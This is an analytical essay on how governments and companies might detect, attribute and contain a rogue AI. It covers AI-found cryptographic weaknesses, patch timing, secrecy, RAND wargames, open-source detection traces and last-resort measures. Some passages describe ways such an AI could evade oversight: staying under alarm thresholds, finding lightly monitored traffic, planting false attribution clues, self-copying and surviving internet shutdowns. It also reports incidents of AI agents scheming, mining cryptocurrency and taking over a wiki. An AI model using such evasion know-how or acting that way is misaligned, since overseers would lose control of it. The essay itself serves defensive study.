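On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist quantum computers. The NSA warned in its advisory that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

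Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed and do not affect the post-quantum standards that the US standards institute NIST has approved. The companies told the government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

A rogue AI with a practical attack on widely used cryptography might be able to forge digital signatures. It could then disguise a malicious program as an update from a trusted supplier, and customers' computers would install it. It might also be able to impersonate a website and collect passwords. It is not publicly known whether these weaknesses would allow any of this. Even if they did, the attack might need more computing power than a hidden AI could get.

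The discoveries have already improved security in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and tightened security around their most capable models. Six other large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined them in supporting a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They hurried partly because of rivalry, as OpenAI and Anthropic pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A server that has switched is protected against these weaknesses whether the attacker is a foreign spy or an AI.

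Green argued in July that AI had become good at breaking codes at nearly the best possible time, because the internet was already changing its cryptographic standards (quoted in Willison 2026). That month, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method. No production system was using HAWK, so the discovery did far less harm than it would have ten years after adoption.

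But secrecy made the switch harder to plan. According to Soghoian, NIST named no affected algorithms in its December 3 statement, and the experts who knew more had promised not to talk. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both main older families of encryption, RSA and elliptic curves. A hospital with money to replace only half its systems this year would not know which half to choose. Soghoian worries that a rushed switch will be expensive and knock important systems offline.

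He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was using them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. If it did know, its secrecy left everyone exposed for years to weaknesses that AI models eventually found anyway, and organizations could have begun an orderly switch much earlier if the NSA had disclosed them.

Withholding the methods is probably right for now, because publishing them would make them available to criminals and to anyone running an open-weight model. But a copy of a model that made the discoveries might still be able to repeat the work, and an AI with access to the laboratory's files could read the results. The companies do not say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, that would be a clear sign that RAND's low rate of rediscovery no longer holds for the most capable models.

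### Finding flaws in order to fix them

Defenders reply that the same AI finds flaws for the people who can fix them. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to about 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). The model found thousands of zero-days this way. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026) reported that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter arguing that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Some of the flaws defenders find will be ones a government was keeping secret, and the software's maker can fix those without the government's permission.

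Flaws can stay open long after they are found, though. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced them, according to *Policy Pulse*. After the maker has written a fix, every user still has to install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once a patch was released, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws on a US government list of those under attack. About 8% were still open after a year.

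A simple model shows how much speed matters. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines get the fix every *h* days, the share still open after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*h*). If an attack becomes available on day *t*, the average machine is then exposed for

(*h* ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

days. The table uses Verizon's 55 days and assumes, for illustration, that building an attack from a published fix used to take the same 22 days that RAND measured for secret flaws.

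| Time to fix half the machines | Attack available after | Machines still open then | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 22 days | 76% | 60 days |
| 55 days | 1 day | 99% | 78 days |
| 5 days | 1 day | 87% | 6 days |

Faster attacks alone increase the average exposure by about a third. If defenders also speed up and fix half the machines in five days, exposure falls to 90% below its original level. Defenders would therefore be much safer than before against an AI that moves slowly to avoid notice. They would gain much less against a worm that tries every machine as soon as the attack exists, because 87% of the machines would still be vulnerable on the first day.

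The model also underestimates how many machines stay unpatched. It predicts that only 1% of machines would still be unpatched after a year at the slower rate, while Verizon found that 8% of flaws were. Littleton's firewall was one such machine, and an AI that needs only a few hundred machines can look for others.

The US government has created Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate the handling of newly found security flaws. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the program's promises overblown but said it could help organizations decide what to fix first. That would help a small water utility with a hundred fixes to make and one technician, but the utility would also need funding for the technician's time and a way to test each fix without shutting off the water.

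## Would secrecy and suspicion of enemies delay recognition of a rogue AI?

Secrecy and suspicion of enemies would probably both delay recognition of a rogue AI. Secrecy can leave each defender with only one odd sign, which means little by itself, and defenders who already suspect an enemy may readily blame it for that sign. A state mobilized for war would be more secretive and suspicious than one at peace, but it would also investigate more intrusions.

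### Evidence in separate hands

Governments classify information whose release could harm national security, and only people with a clearance may read it. The most sensitive material goes into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, so officers in the same building may not know what their colleagues are working on. This limits what one spy can steal, but it may also leave nobody able to compare two reports of the same intruder.

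Suppose an intelligence agency secretly watches a server abroad and sees someone using it to control computers at an American hospital. A detailed warning might reveal that the agency is watching the server, so the agency may delay the warning or remove the details. A hospital that learns only that it "may be at risk" doesn't know what to look for in its logs. Meanwhile, a cloud company has closed an account opened with false papers, and a bank has blocked a strange series of payments. If one AI is behind all three incidents, nobody has enough evidence to recognize it.

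Suppose that 20 organizations each find one sign of a rogue AI, and that an analyst who saw any three of the signs would recognize the pattern. If each organization independently has a 50% chance of reporting its sign to that analyst, the analyst will almost certainly see at least three. If each has a 10% chance, the probability of seeing at least three falls to about 32%. Compartments can also prevent recognition when every organization reports. For example, if the 20 reports go to ten agencies, two to each, and the agencies do not compare them, no analyst sees more than two signs.

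Companies keep breaches quiet for fear of lawsuits, losing customers and helping competitors. A government that admits a breach also tells the enemy which attack worked. Delays can be long even in peacetime: the operator of the Medicare portal learned of its breach almost three months late. Investigations can also end before anyone has put the evidence together, as happened when the government dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board. Officials who identify a hidden agent may be unable to reveal it, as with some of the spies in the Venona cables.

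For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI, computer security and investigation about how to detect an AI outside human control. Many of the specialists would not ordinarily share their analysis with one another, so the researchers promised them anonymity. Useful evidence would include network traffic, unusual computing bills and purchasing records, but the researchers found no institution that combined these to look for such an AI.

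Mobilization can also bring defenders together. Gold Eagle, the US program for handling newly found software flaws, pools reports from government and industry. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) lists CISA, the Treasury and Defense departments, and outside organizations the government did not name as participants. At the time, the government had not said how it would protect the sensitive data, which could make companies reluctant to contribute. Gold Eagle should close some of the holes a rogue AI could use, but a list of flaws does not show who has exploited them. Hospitals, banks and cloud companies would also need to share signs of intrusion.

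### What secrecy protects

Some secrecy would make a rogue AI easier to catch because, as Generous and colleagues warn, AI learns from public accounts of how defenders work. A model may have learned from thousands of obscure reports on network monitoring that a criminal might never read.

The same fact can help both outside critics and an AI. For example, outsiders could see a weakness in Anthropic's monitoring once they knew that the company checked only 0.2% of some internal traffic. A model that learned this could also work out where its requests were least likely to be checked.

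Defenders lose little by publishing a method that looks for something an AI cannot easily avoid. An AI that copies itself to a new machine has to move a large file and then use powerful processors, even if it knows defenders are watching for both. But if it knows that an alarm sounds after 100 failed logins, it can stop at 99. It therefore makes sense to keep exact thresholds and test questions secret while disclosing that an incident happened, which addresses were involved and what the intruder did. Other defenders need those details to search their own systems, and the intruder already knows them.

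Keeping a document secret from the public also doesn't hide it from an AI that works inside the agency and has permission to read it. A government that moves its discussions of rogue AI onto classified networks and then installs AI agents there could end up hiding its plans from the public while leaving them open to the system it is worried about.

### The secret testing framework

In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before release. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

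Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the records in August and sued for them on September 1. The government soon released 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), a blog post by a critic of the AI industry. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had declined to produce the key documents despite that agreement.

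In an October 30 letter, the government refused to release any of its 30 records on the framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying index, which lists 60 pages in total. The records include the seven-page framework, dated July 31, and a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories naming the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that some records contained confidential business information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

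There may be good reasons to withhold some of this. Foreign hackers would like to know which companies have early access to a powerful model, and a model could prepare for test questions it had read. But a seven-page framework probably contains few test questions. The government could at least disclose whether its reviewers check for attempts by a model to copy itself or evade monitoring. Without that information, independent researchers cannot warn that the review has missed something.

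In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) complains that the executive branch can decide which companies release their models without oversight from Congress, the public or outside technical experts. Allen was writing for Protect Democracy, which has an interest in the case, but the point about outside experts applies to safety as well as politics. There is no evidence that this secrecy has delayed the discovery of a rogue AI, but it means few people could tell if the reviewers were looking for the wrong thing.

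### Who did it? RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how American officials might react if they did not know who was attacking them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in the spring of 2025. Each run lasted about two hours and had different players, who acted as members of the Principals Committee, the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security advisor.

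The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were reported around the world. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

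In every run, the players argued about who was behind the attack and whether China was involved, because their preferred responses depended on the answer.

| Who is to blame | Response the players favored | What it would mean for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | China is the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | China is a welcome partner |
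| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | China's rapid cooperation is necessary |

The players could not see how to do all of this at once. The United States could hardly send forces toward Taiwan while asking China to open its networks to a joint search. Waiting for better evidence was also risky, because the players thought more attacks might follow. Uncertainty about those attacks made them lean toward more aggressive and disruptive action, so a government might be most tempted to act forcefully when it knew least about the attacker.

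The players also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government could take these steps on the first day without accusing anyone. But the players doubted that the United States could shut down only the right machines, since private companies own most of them and some come from abroad.

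By the second turn, many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the AI had already spread so far. In all four runs they wanted a private channel, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI with China. They also wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems that officials would use to coordinate.

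These results are better evidence of how officials would reason than of what would happen. RAND lists 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts. The organizers invited many of them for their knowledge of AI, so these participants may have been quicker than a typical official to suspect an AI. All the participants played Americans, so the exercise did not test how China would answer a request for help. The organizers also made small changes to the scenario between runs.

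More importantly, the players learned after a week that an AI was responsible. In a real attack, nobody would arrive to confirm this, and by then a country might already have retaliated against the wrong enemy. The exercise also began with deaths and broken machines, whereas an AI that only rented processors and copied passwords would give nobody a reason to call such a meeting. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and plan further runs, including some in which the players can identify an attacker quickly.

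### Mistaking an AI for an enemy, or an enemy for an AI

Investigators usually identify an attacker from its tools, its servers, its choice of victims and its mistakes. A rogue AI could resemble a foreign state in all four. It might connect through the same hijacked routers as Volt Typhoon, or use an attack program copied from a government. If it ran on Qwen or another Chinese open-weight model, notes it left behind might be in Chinese, even if nobody in China had ever instructed it. It could also plant such clues deliberately.

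War would make investigators more likely to mistake a rogue AI for a human enemy, even if they reasoned well. Suppose they find evidence that a rogue AI would be ten times as likely as a human enemy to leave. If they believed beforehand that an AI was behind one in ten unexplained attacks, the evidence raises the probability of an AI to about 53%. If a war has multiplied the enemy's attacks, so that an AI is behind only one in 100, the same evidence raises it to about 9%. The investigators would then be right to suspect the enemy first. A second, independent clue of the same strength would only make the two explanations about equally likely, and they might not look for one unless someone had suggested that an AI could be responsible. Even in peacetime, the developers of the AI agent ROME first suspected an outside hacker when their own model began mining cryptocurrency.

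A government could also make the reverse mistake and blame a rogue AI for an attack that people directed. In the hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude did most of the work, so a victim who saw only the traffic might have thought that an AI was acting alone. A state could exploit this by attacking with AI and then claiming that the system had escaped. The victim's government might prefer to believe that claim, because a rogue AI's attack would not oblige it to go to war.

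Generous and colleagues warn that AI may make it impossible to say confidently who is responsible for an attack, partly because it can produce false evidence. Deterrence depends on attribution, since a state that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation. An enemy could falsely blame a rogue AI for its own attack. The possibility of a real rogue AI would make that excuse more believable, so a government that publicly prepared for one could make it easier for the enemy to deny responsibility.

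A state might launch an AI against an enemy's networks and then lose control of it. The first attack would be an act of war, but the AI might carry out later ones without anyone's orders. The state that launched the AI would know most about how to stop it, but it would have to admit to the first attack to help.

### Would hostile states compare evidence?

If China were falsely accused, it might have to show American investigators records from its own networks to prove that its hackers were not involved. Those records could reveal real spying operations or weaknesses the United States could exploit, and the Americans might still think they were forged. Even OpenAI and Hugging Face, which had every reason to cooperate, took about a day to combine their evidence after the July attack. Two governments on the edge of war would take longer. Rivalry has already damaged one joint effort, the UN panel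 on North Korea that Russia vetoed.

Enemy countries could begin by sharing evidence that reveals very little. If both found a suspicious set of model weights on hijacked servers, each could calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and they could compare the results. Identical files have identical hashes, and the hash reveals neither the weights nor where they were found. A match would suggest that both countries were dealing with the same system, though it would mean little if the file were an ordinary open-weight model. Further training would change the hash, and a match could not show whether a person was directing the AI.

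The private channel that RAND's players wanted would help with this kind of exchange. Officials on both sides would need to agree beforehand on what evidence would persuade them, because a proposal first made during an attack may look like a trick. Rival governments have a common interest, since a rogue AI on Chinese servers could threaten both. But sharing becomes much less attractive if either government thinks it can capture the AI and use it.

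### Searching without classified information

Investigators outside government can avoid some of these problems by using public evidence. Journalists and arms-control researchers already do this with satellite photographs, company records and social media, a practice called open-source intelligence. Bollinger and colleagues studied how to apply it to AI and concluded that it was partly feasible and worth building now. They rated 12 kinds of trace, including these six.

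| Trace | Feasibility of collecting it | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, reported by users, in which an AI disobeys or manipulates people | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is really doing | Medium | High |
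| Unexpected outside connections or copies of an AI | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because an AI can easily slow down |

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used the first method. It searched more than 183,000 conversations that people had posted publicly and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose almost fivefold, though part of that rise could reflect more people using AI agents and posting about them. The method also depends on a user noticing something odd and making it public, so it is better at finding misbehaving assistants than at finding an AI hiding on a stranger's server.

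Bollinger and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting a hidden AI through its traffic to the few large cloud providers that run the leading models. An agent that needs one of these models has to send it requests, and the provider could notice an unusual pattern. Monitoring this traffic would miss an AI that ran its own weights, as the Qwen models did when they copied themselves. Bollinger and colleagues also suggest that outsiders can monitor the traffic without special access. This seems optimistic, because cloud providers and sellers of model access can see it much better than anyone else.

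Open sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most useful evidence is often in private logs, and outsiders can see less when an AI runs on a company's own machines. In 2026, outsiders had a chance of noticing the OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki, but could not have seen the message board that other agents had built inside OpenAI.

Bollinger and colleagues recommend an international monitoring body that is independent of AI companies and of any single country. It could publish evidence that both American and Chinese experts could check, which neither government could easily do with its own secrets. They think philanthropists could pay for a first version now. The body would still need companies to share records, and it would have to decide which detection methods to keep secret from the AI systems it was trying to detect.

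### Deciding when to respond

Spotting a warning sign is useful only if someone knows how to respond. In another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no agreed list of warning signs and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

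Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition, track computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose a danger. They want developers to write rules for raising an alarm and practice using them. OpenAI has one such rule, with a 30-minute threshold for unresolved alerts, but it applies only to that company. Most of these proposals require laws and staff more than new technology, so a government could begin immediately.

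The RAND report offers less assurance about stopping an AI that has already escaped. It describes ordinary security tools as essential but possibly insufficient, and containment may fail if an AI controls substantial resources before anyone notices. Mandatory reporting would therefore be most useful early, when a company might still prefer not to disclose an odd incident.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, an automatic cutoff can stop them, much as exchanges halt trading when prices collapse. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and governments could install such cutoffs now with little political difficulty. An AI that deliberately resists control would adapt to a fixed cutoff, so officials would need measures they could escalate, from isolating one site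 to shutting down networks and power. They would also have to remove the AI before restoring service, because hidden copies could start running again.

Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work when detection and verification are poor, which would help a state that may have misidentified its attacker. A cutoff that isolates a data center when its machines start attacking others would stop either a rogue AI or a foreign hacker, and investigators could identify the culprit afterward. But the plan's highest level of response accepts catastrophic damage to prevent something worse, and nobody should take such steps on a guess. The plan also leaves out detection, verification and relations between states, the parts of the problem that secrecy and rivalry make hardest.

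### Last resorts

If an AI had spread around the world and threatened human survival, a government might consider much more drastic measures. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably attempt alone and at short notice: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialized AI. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

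Nuclear weapons detonated high above the ground would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics, but buildings weaken it. A windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside about tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. Each detonation would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. The damage to power grids might also hurt people more than it hurts the AI.

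Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. The United States would have to convince them beforehand that it was attacking an AI, when they might think the AI was an American invention. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using a pulse could be met. He also notes that if authorities knew which data centers the AI was using, they could simply cut the power.

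To shut down the internet, the government could try to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. It would be more practical to shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organizations that operate these servers have headquarters in US territory. The other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many computers keep copies of the addresses for about a day, and an AI could avoid relying on the system by storing the addresses itself.

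Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. But disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important cable groups might disrupt most traffic. Any of these shutdowns would at best contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

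Vermeer thinks specialized AI has a somewhat better chance, although nobody has built and tested it for this purpose. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processors that the rogue AI needed. Another would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. This second kind would have an advantage if its owners ran it on whole data centers while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. But it would need enough freedom to beat a capable opponent, and with that freedom it could become a second system that nobody controlled.

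Vermeer leaves open combining these measures but puts more weight on prevention and on plans that countries agree on before a crisis. A hunting program would need such an agreement almost as much as an electromagnetic pulse would. If the United States sent one into Chinese data centers without warning, the centers' defenders would see American software breaking in and deleting files.
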